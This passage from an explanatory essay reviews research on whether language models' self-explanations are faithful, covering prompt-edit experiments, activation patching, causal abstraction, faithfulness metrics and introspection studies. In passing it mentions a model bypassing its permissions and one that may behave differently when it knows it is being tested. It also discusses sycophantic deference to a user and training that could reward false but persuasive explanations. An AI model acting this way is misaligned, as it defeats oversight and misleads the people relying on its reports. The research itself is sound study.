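Either name alone produces few errors, so most of Gemma's errors come from the combination. Someone who renamed only "max" might have concluded that this word was the whole cause. The last two rows are evidence against the explanations that the surrounding program confused Gemma or that Gemma lacked information about the parameters.

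Changing only the names comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions on interventions, so these results are good evidence that the error depends on the names. According to the investigator's explanation, the names also override the model's own arithmetic. None of these edits tests that claim, which is about the model's internal steps. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured outcomes and don't treat the written explanations as ground truth.

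The same procedure can expose a misleading chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was also first in the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses (13 percent), about as often as random choice would (14 percent). The show's popularity hadn't changed, so popularity wasn't enough to produce the choice. Popularity may still have made some difference, since being last could have counted against the show.

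### Filtering out bad edits

An edit to a long prompt can easily change more than the investigator intended. Karvonen and colleagues therefore filtered the experiments before using them to test predictions. From each investigation, they first turned up to four experiments into claims, each stating that a certain edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. Three filters followed:

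- Concreteness: A judge scores how specific the proposed cause is. This removes cases where, for instance, several elements of a story together make a certain character name more likely.
- Reproducibility: Another agent reads only a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and makes its own version. The claim stays if the effect recurs.
- Single factor: A judge that doesn't know the outcome compares the two prompts and flags edits that change more than one thing.

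For Gemma, the first filter cut 4,433 claims to 1,637 and also balanced true and false claims. The next two filters cut the set to 1,433 and then 1,294. These two protect against confounding, since an accidental side effect of one wording is unlikely to recur in another. The first filter is meant to keep behaviors with simple causes, so results on the filtered claims are a weaker guide to behavior that depends on many small influences.

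### Can reading the model's activity replace the experiment?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test the three tools mentioned earlier, which read a model's internal activity. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A *natural-language autoencoder* turns the activity into a written description. A *sparse autoencoder* splits the activity into features with short labels. The predictor could consult a tool up to five times but couldn't change anything inside the model, because that would come close to running the experiment.

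Each score below is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
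| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini less accurate. The tools did influence the predictors, however. With the written descriptions, Claude predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

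In one case from an earlier run, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc", so it had apparently copied the name from there. But the descriptions of Gemma's activity mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these descriptions, the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

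These descriptions may well have been true. Gemma could have represented xqc as a famous streamer but chosen the name by copying it from the prompt. His fame would then have been correlated with the choice without causing it, like the barometer reading. A tool's readings can therefore be true even if they don't improve predictions. Many readings also seem to have repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation, so they wouldn't have improved its predictions even if they were true.

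The result does weaken causal conclusions drawn from such readings. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post that accompanies the paper, notes that Anthropic's published evaluations often use these tools to say what a model believed, for example that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Such a claim could be true without explaining the model's behavior. It is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions without that belief. The post recommends treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by intervention.

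One of the paper's co-authors argues in a comment on the post that the tools may be more useful where prompt edits are impractical. For example, a model might avoid harming someone because it recognizes that it is being tested. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would need to write a convincing scenario in which the model could cause serious harm, which is hard. CHIVE's experiments only cover behaviors that depend on something a prompt edit can change, so they don't measure how well the tools do in such cases.

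### Copying a value from one run to another

Even perfect prompt edits can't settle some questions about internal steps. In the earlier example of a model that rates a patient's risk and outputs an urgency score, Account 1 (urgency = symptoms + 3 × risk) and Account 2 (urgency = 7 × symptoms) agreed about every patient. *Activation patching* can tell them apart. As Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, describe it, the method takes three runs. A *clean* run uses the original input. A *corrupted* run uses an altered input that should lead to a different output. A *patched* run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one internal value with the value from the clean run. If Account 1 is correct, the result looks like this:

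| Run | Symptoms | Risk rating | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Patched | 1 | 4, copied from the clean run | 13 |

The *total effect* of the change in symptoms is 14 − 7 = 7 points. The *indirect effect*, which passes through the risk rating, is 13 − 7 = 6 points. The remaining point comes directly from the symptoms. If Account 2 were correct, the patched run would give 7, and the indirect effect would be 0.

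In a language model, the output is usually the probability of an answer. The copied value is a long list of numbers that one layer computes at one word. Researchers repeat the patched run for each layer and word to find where the relevant information passes.

What the experiment shows depends on how researchers corrupt the input. An older method adds random noise to the numbers that represent certain words. When Yeo and colleagues tried this on a small Gemma model, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. When they instead replaced the words with others that called for the opposite answer, the model switched to that answer. Replacing words gives a clearer comparison, because copying a value back then restores a particular piece of information rather than just repairing general disruption.

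### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

Patching can show that a value matters. To claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers also need to say which internal values correspond to which steps, and check that changing them has the effects that the algorithm implies. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this precise with the idea of *causal abstraction*. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if the two still agree after matching interventions:

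translation of (network after an intervention) = simple model after the matching intervention

The interventions are usually the interchange interventions mentioned earlier, which on neural networks are the same operation as activation patching. A simplified version of an example from Geiger and colleagues shows how the test works. A network reads four numbers, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching numbers or neither does. The proposed algorithm has two steps:

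1. Check whether x₁ = x₂, and whether x₃ = x₄.
2. Answer yes if the two checks give the same result.

The network computes four intermediate values, then a final one:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)  
y = the difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, ignoring its sign

The network answers yes if y is 0. We want to test the claim that h₁ and h₂ together hold the result of the first check, where two zeros mean that x₁ and x₂ match. We run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, then copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run.

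| Run | x₁ to x₄ | h₁ and h₂ | h₃ and h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

Both ordinary runs output "no", but the patched run outputs "yes". The algorithm implies this because the patch changes the first check's result to "no match", the same as the second's.

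A rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. It gives the right answer for all 16 possible inputs, so no test on inputs and outputs can rule it out. If h₁ and h₂ held the result of comparing x₁ with x₃, the swap should have changed nothing, because x₁ and x₃ differ in both the base and the source. The answer did change, so h₁ and h₂ do not hold that result, although other values would need checking too.

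*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts correctly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network. There are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source here. The first algorithm predicts all 256 outcomes correctly, while the rival predicts 128, which is no better than guessing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, in practice, researchers look for an approximate fit when they study large language models.

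### Patching as a test of explanations

Yeo and colleagues applied patching to self-explanations. They measured how much each word and layer contributed to the model's answer, then did the same for its post-hoc explanation. Their score, *Causal Faithfulness*, is the cosine similarity of the two sets of effects, which compares their patterns but not their overall size. If three words have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on the answer and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 on the explanation, the score is 1.

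In tests of the base and chat versions of three Gemma 2 models on three tasks, the chat version scored higher in all nine comparisons. For example, when the smallest model had to judge whether a statement made sense, the base version scored −0.06 and the chat version scored 0.44.

But the score measures whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same parts of the input, not whether the explanation is true. In one example, the model was given a sentence about girls decorating a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains and asked whether the curtains were red. It correctly said no, but explained that the sentence gave no information about their color. The explanation scored 0.74. It could be an accurate report of how the model misread the sentence, but we can't tell from the score.

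The 2025 study of how Claude adds 36 and 59 tested Claude's explanation more directly by comparing its steps with those researchers found inside the model. Other work since 2024 has examined whether faithfulness scores favor the right explanations and whether patched states are realistic.

### Testing the tests

To test a measure of faithfulness, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava create them by changing what a model treats as fact. In most experiments, they state the new fact in the prompt. One version of a model might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is more faithful to the first version than "Rihanna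 is a lawyer".

They define a measure's *causal diagnosticity* as the share of such pairs in which it gives the more faithful explanation the higher score. Choosing at random would give 0.50. They tried two models on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. The table shows the lowest and highest of the eight results for each measure.

| Measure | What it checks | Lowest | Highest |
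|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps predict the answer to the same question | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | Whether answer and explanation depend on the same words | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | The same, for reasoning before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 |
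| Early answering | Whether cutting the reasoning short affects the answer | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the reasoning with dots affects the answer | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether errors in the reasoning affect the answer | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives a rewording of the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in only five of its eight results. No measure did so on multi-step questions.

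The near-zero scores in the first two rows are weaker evidence against those tests than they appear, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and tests with only a few possible scores produce many ties. For example, a reader can predict "no" from either explanation of Rihanna's profession, so both explanations get the same simulatability score. In one comparison, early answering scored 0.030 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.752 when it used the change in the answer's probability.

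Testing simulatability on related inputs, as in Mayne and colleagues' study, could distinguish the two explanations. If asked "Is Rihanna a researcher?", the first edited model should answer yes and the second no. The explanations imply different answers, so for each model, only one would help a reader predict the answer. The result in the table therefore provides little evidence about tests of this kind.

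The edits may also fail. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that matched its new facts than to the other one. The models did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies. The most extreme CC-SHAP scores all come from the analogies, so they may reflect failed edits as much as the quality of the measure.

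### States that never occur naturally

Swapping values can put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. The swap in the four-number example avoids this problem because the input 1, 0, 0, 1 produces the same intermediate values. In a larger network, each copied number may be normal even though the combination isn't. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods moved models away from their natural states. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied the strength of a feature by up to 15 in some experiments.

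Their example of the danger is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It holds four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds them into three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)  
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)  
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The model answers A if any unit is above zero. A researcher who wants to turn a B into an A adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B state.

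| State | h₁ to h₄ | Units 1 to 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B state plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |

The answer changes as the researcher hoped, but only because the experiment activates unit 3, which is never active for natural inputs. The result seems to confirm an account of how the network recognizes an A, even though the change came from a different mechanism.

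Some unnatural states are harmless. If the later layers don't use the unusual part, it can't affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim being tested, since a change that doesn't affect the output can still disturb a step that someone wants to study. A patch can also seem harmless in one context and alter the model's behavior in another, and nobody can test every context.

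One remedy is to keep patched states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues trained the method that locates a variable inside a language model, adding a small penalty for straying from natural states to the usual training. Patched states moved closer to natural ones, and the swaps stayed as accurate. In a separate test on artificial data, they compared the usual training with training on a version of the penalty alone. The distance between natural and patched states was 0.032 with the usual training and 0.007 with the penalty alone, and the swaps worked more than 99 percent of the time with either. They say the penalty lowers the risk that a hidden route becomes active but can't guarantee that none will.

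Another remedy is to detect such states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags a patched state if it lies more than 2 units from the average of natural states, on a scale adjusted for how much those states vary. It then labels the state harmless if the patch changes the output by less than a tenth of the original difference. Both thresholds are rough. In 100 dimensions, ordinary states typically lie about 10 units from the average on such a scale, so the tool would flag nearly every state unless it adjusts for the number of dimensions. A large effect also doesn't prove that the patch used an unnatural route.

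### Components that compensate

Researchers often test a component by removing it and seeing whether the output changes. If another component takes over, the output may stay the same even though the removed component produced the original output. The model that copied a hint but could have worked out the answer had such a backup.

Researchers with access to the model's interior have a solution that prompt edits don't provide. They can record what the backup did in the original run, then hold it at that value while they remove the main component. If the answer now changes, the main component was a cause under Halpern's definition. But holding the backup fixed may itself put the model in an unnatural state, since the model would normally never fail both to copy the hint and to work out the answer.

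Researchers also have to find the backup components first. With 20 components that might stand in for one another, there are about a million combinations to try removing. Grant and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that current methods can't easily list all such combinations. So if removing one component doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the component does nothing.

### Translations that fit any algorithm

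In the four-number example, the network's numbers were translated into the algorithm's steps by a simple rule in which two zeros meant a match. Sutter and colleagues showed that if researchers allow translations of any complexity, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. A perfect score on interchange interventions may then be no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

Their proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all information in the input and can lead to every possible output. A complicated enough translation can then recover the input from the network's state, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose a new state that makes the network give the required answer, so the translation carries out the algorithm instead of the network.

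The researchers tried this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names, then picks the person who isn't giving. They matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random internal numbers. Those models couldn't do the task, so the algorithm can't have described how they did it.

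Some evidence supports the safeguard of allowing only linear translations, which here do little more than rotate the model's numbers. In a model with 410 million parameters, the fit of these translations improved roughly in step with the model's performance during training. But linear translations could miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

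Another safeguard is to test a translation on new cases. The proof guarantees that a perfect translation exists for a given set of cases, but not that it will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex translation on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. If the translation had captured a step that compares the order of names, it should have predicted the effects of swaps for the new names too.

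## Does predictive success show that a model knows why it acted?

An experiment can show that a model's stated reason is true without showing how the model came to state it. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's chest pain as its reason. It may have drawn on information about its own processing, or it may have made a guess that anyone could make from a medical textbook. The explanation is equally true and equally useful for predicting the model's behavior in either case.

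Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, they name a factor that seems plausible given their ideas about what usually causes such a response. *Stranger than Fiction*, a later article on such invented reasons, describes their best-known experiment, in which people in a consumer survey chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly favored the pair furthest to the right, but the reasons they gave didn't mention position. Qwen3-8B did much the same when it picked the first television show on a list and gave the show's popularity as the reason.

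Nisbett and Wilson thought people's reports of why they acted tend to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible. But on this view, the reports are right only because people's general theory of what causes behavior happens to fit the case.

A self-report can be true without depending on the process it describes. Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses, 90 because of chest pain and 10 because of cholesterol, and always names chest pain as the reason. Ninety of its reports are true, but an outsider could have written all of them. The other ten are false, and a reader can't tell which ones they are. A report that doesn't depend on the process won't change when the process does, so it would be odd to say that the model *knew* its reason, even when the report is true.

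Outside observers tend to give the same reasons for a choice as the person who made it, and Nisbett and Wilson also counted this as evidence against introspection. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critical reply, objected that this comparison is confounded. We should also expect agreement if the person knows the reason and the observer guesses it correctly.

A more informative test is whether people explain their own choices better than observers do. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes or two movies, each described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and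 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and could earn money by working out that person's weights, but they were less accurate than that person. People therefore seem to have some access to how they make choices of this kind.

### Swapping explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question, then measured again how much the explanations helped predictors from outside both families. The last column of the table divides the NSG for the replacement explanations by the NSG for the self-explanations.

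| Model family | NSG with own explanations (%) | NSG with outsiders' explanations (%) | Outsiders' share of the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

Outsiders' explanations provide about 88 to 95 percent of the gain. The models' own explanations do better by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. If predictors are wrong 30 percent of the time without an explanation, this advantage adds 5 to 13 correct predictions in every 1,000.

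These percentages show that a high NSG is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because an explanation written by another model can produce most of the same NSG. They don't show that most of what a model writes about itself is false. If two models both diagnose heart disease because of chest pain, either one's explanation is true of the other. The swap test favors such cases because it uses only outside models that gave the same answer.

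The remaining advantage is small but probably real, since the 95 percent confidence interval is above zero for every family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, meaning information about their own processing that an outside observer of their inputs and outputs can't use. Some of the advantage might come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which outsiders don't see. But the Gemma models, the only ones in the study that don't reason this way, also did better with their own explanations.

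In their summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about themselves during training. For example, a model might generally treat age as the main risk factor for heart disease. That tendency would influence both its diagnoses and what it writes about heart disease, so its explanations would mention age more often than an outsider's, and they would usually be right. But the model could still name age in the rare case where age played no part.

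The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because each had matched the reference model on one question and had no record of its other answers. The swap test therefore can't show that the extra information is unavailable to an observer who has studied the model's behavior.

### Giving an outsider the same evidence

Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider such a record. Their system, CHIVE, had already measured how thousands of prompt edits changed models' behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes/no questions about these results. Each model was trained once on questions about its own behavior and once on questions about the other's, with 23,944 examples each time. If a model has privileged access, it should learn to predict itself better than the other model learns to predict it.

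On more than 1,300 new claims about each of the two models, the outsider matched the model trained on itself. All four trained versions came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had seen only the conversation.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with nearly the same pair of models. In one task, the models predicted how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if researchers removed a hint. In another, they predicted the effect of activation patching. The table shows how often each model was exactly right about both whether the output would change and what it would become.

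| Model that predicts Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint (%) | Patching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it appears only after a model has learned the general patterns in another model's behavior, which takes more data when the behaviors are varied.

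The tasks themselves may also explain it. Qwen can predict what it would answer without the hint by, in effect, working out the question without the hint and reporting the result. Llama can do this too, but it gets its own answer rather than Qwen's. This shortcut is much harder to use on CHIVE's claims, which are often about something in a long written response, such as whether the response misstates the range of a function. If this is what happened, Qwen's advantage over an outsider is that it can run itself, which would let it find out what it is going to answer but not why.

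Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that a closely related model can share the advantage. When they trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77.0 against 76.2 on a 100-point scale), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues think an explainer does better the more its internal activity resembles that of the model it explains.

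Other results are just as uneven. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behavior, though success on one task doesn't readily carry over to others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models had to judge temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

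### What counts as introspection?

Outperforming an outsider is indirect evidence that a report depends on the process it describes. A direct test changes something inside the model and checks whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, builds this into a definition. A model's description of its internal state counts as introspective if it meets four criteria:

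- Accuracy: The description is correct.
- Grounding: The description depends causally on the state, so it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but training may simply have taught it to write those words.
- Internality: The influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output. A model that reads its previous replies and infers that something has gone wrong is in the same position as any other reader.
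- Metacognitive representation: The model registers that it is in the state before it describes it. If researchers stimulate the word "love" inside a model, it may write "I am thinking about love" only because that word was the likeliest to come next.

A simulatability test measures none of these directly, though it comes closest to accuracy.

Lindsey tested grounding by injecting concepts into a model's activity. For "all caps", for example, Lindsey took the model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

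Another experiment comes closer to asking a model why it acted. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This report clearly depended on an earlier internal state, but it was false, since Lindsey had put the word there. So grounding a report in an internal state doesn't guarantee that it's accurate, at least when someone has tampered with that state.

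*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the injection test doesn't show what a model is detecting. In Lindsey's trials, a model was in an unusual state exactly when someone had altered its activity, so it could have been detecting either the alteration or the unusual state. The paper added trials with a different kind of interference that did not count as an injection. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even after the researchers had told them to distinguish injections from the other interference.

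The best evidence that ordinary self-explanations can be grounded comes from *Introspective Coupling* by Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether and how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The correct statements came from experiments on the model before training. During training, they also penalized the model for changing its ordinary answers. Some of these answers changed anyway, so some of the statements it was learning were no longer true of it.

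On questions where its old and new behavior differed, the trained model described the new behavior 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments and 63 percent for refusals. Nobody had trained it to do this. When Guo and colleagues left out the penalty, the model described its old behavior better than its new one.

Guo and colleagues also patched the model's internal activity in many places and compared the effect on its answer with the effect on its statement. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the one trained without it. Much the same activity therefore influences both the penalty-trained model's answer and what it says about that answer, as grounding requires. These statements are still forecasts, though. "My answer would change to B" correctly implies that the hint matters, but it doesn't describe how the hint had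 its effect. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have complete access to their own computations.

### Training on predictive success

If predictive explanations are good, researchers can train models to write more of them. Hase and Potts do this with a method they call Counterfactual Simulation Training. It has five steps:

1. Make pairs of questions. In one version, the first question contains a planted hint and the second is the same question without it. In the other version, a language model writes a general related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least".
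2. Have the model answer both questions, writing out its reasoning.
3. Show a predictor the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and have it guess the second answer.
4. If it guesses wrong, have the model rewrite its own reasoning. For hints, the instructions tell it to state openly that the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts, until the predictor guesses correctly.
5. Train the model to produce the successful reasoning more often and the failed reasoning less often. Then repeat from step 2, for up to six rounds.

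Apart from a tiny constant, training minimizes this quantity for each example:

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))

Here p(good) is the probability that the model writes the successful reasoning and its answer, and p(bad) is the same for the failed reasoning. R is a weight that depends on whether the predictor guessed better or worse with the reasoning than without it.

With rewriting, the model reached a certain score in two hours, while a version that only rewarded the model's own successful attempts took more than ten. Rewriting also worked better on hints the model had not seen in training.

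In tests with planted hints, training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean, the score that penalizes both misses and false alarms, by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the predictor recognized 12 percent of the influenced answers before training and 87 percent after, with false alarms below 3 percent.

The gain on general questions was only about 2 points, and some of it didn't come from better reasoning. On legal questions and one of two sets of ethical questions, the predictor also improved when it didn't see the reasoning. The model's answers had become easier to predict, so its score rose even though its explanations were no more informative. But on the logic questions and the other ethical questions, the reasoning's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

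Training also helped little with hints that argue *against* an option, such as a comment that marks an answer as incorrect. These hints changed the answers of Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, nearly as often as ordinary hints did. Training raised the G-mean from 34 to 72 percent for ordinary hints, but only from 53 to 57 percent for dissuading hints. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is how models handle negation. They also found that training on hints didn't improve explanations on general questions, nor did training on general questions improve explanations on hints.

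### Truer explanations or higher scores?

For ordinary hints, the trained model's explanations seem to be truer. The researchers know which answers a hint changed because they also ran each question without the hint. The model rarely reported that a hint had influenced its answer when it hadn't, so it had not merely learned to report an influence every time.

Even so, the explanations may be accurate only in saying that the hint affected the answer. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no without giving her opinion as a reason. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. The experiment confirms that her opinion changed the answer, but not that the model first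 reached its own verdict and then deferred to her. The training rewards that account because a predictor can infer from it what the model would have answered without her opinion, which would still be true if the model had invented the steps.

Training can also make an explanation true by changing the process it describes. A model that learns to write out its own verdict before deferring to the user may start to reason in that order. Li and colleagues propose deliberately training a model's behavior to match its explanations. This might make the model easier to oversee, but it wouldn't show that its earlier explanations were true.

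Karvonen and colleagues compared training on predictions with training on explanations. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit would change its behavior, and another to explain its behavior in its own words, using the causes that CHIVE had found. They trained neither copy on planted hints but tested both on them. They asked the first whether its answer would change without the hint, and the second why it had given its answer. The hint had changed the answer in exactly half the cases, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

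| Training | Test | Credits the hint when it mattered (%) | Credits the hint when it didn't (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Moral judgments | 82 | 9 | 86.5 |
| Predictions | Exam questions | 83 | 53 | 65.0 |
| Explanations | Moral judgments | 84 | 82 | 51.0 |
| Explanations | Exam questions | 59 | 58 | 50.5 |

Before training, Qwen almost never mentioned the hint in its explanations. The copy trained on explanations mentioned it often, but about equally often whether or not the hint had mattered. It had learned to give the kind of reason researchers look for without learning when that reason was true. The copy trained to predict its own behavior could often tell when the hint had mattered, at least for moral judgments. So a model can learn to predict its own behavior even when the same model, trained to explain itself, does no better than chance. Training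 on explanations did help a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, whose accuracy rose from 59 to 68 percent.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the trained explanations to five predictors and had them predict how other prompt edits would change the models' behavior. The explanations made the weaker predictors more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate. Many of the explanations' confident, specific claims about which edits would matter were wrong. Relying on them was still better than guessing for the weaker predictors, but the stronger ones could already predict well from the conversation. If the researchers had used only weak predictors, they would have concluded that the training worked.

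One result suggests that the trained explanations improved. When CHIVE had traced a behavior to a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the trained models named the trigger more often than the untrained ones did. Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same system produced both the training data and the test.

Training a model against a predictive test also makes a high score on that test weaker evidence that its explanations are true. Training rewards whatever helps a predictor, so it can teach the model to write false explanations that help. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, false explanations helped 30 percent of the time, and an explanation that helped had a 75 percent probability of being true. If training raises the share of false explanations that help to 75 percent, that probability falls to about 55 percent.

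Researchers can check for this with causes that played no part in the training. Dissuading hints are one such check, and Hase and Potts's method gained only 4 points on them. Patching is another, because it can show whether a model's explanation still matches the process after researchers change that process inside the model.
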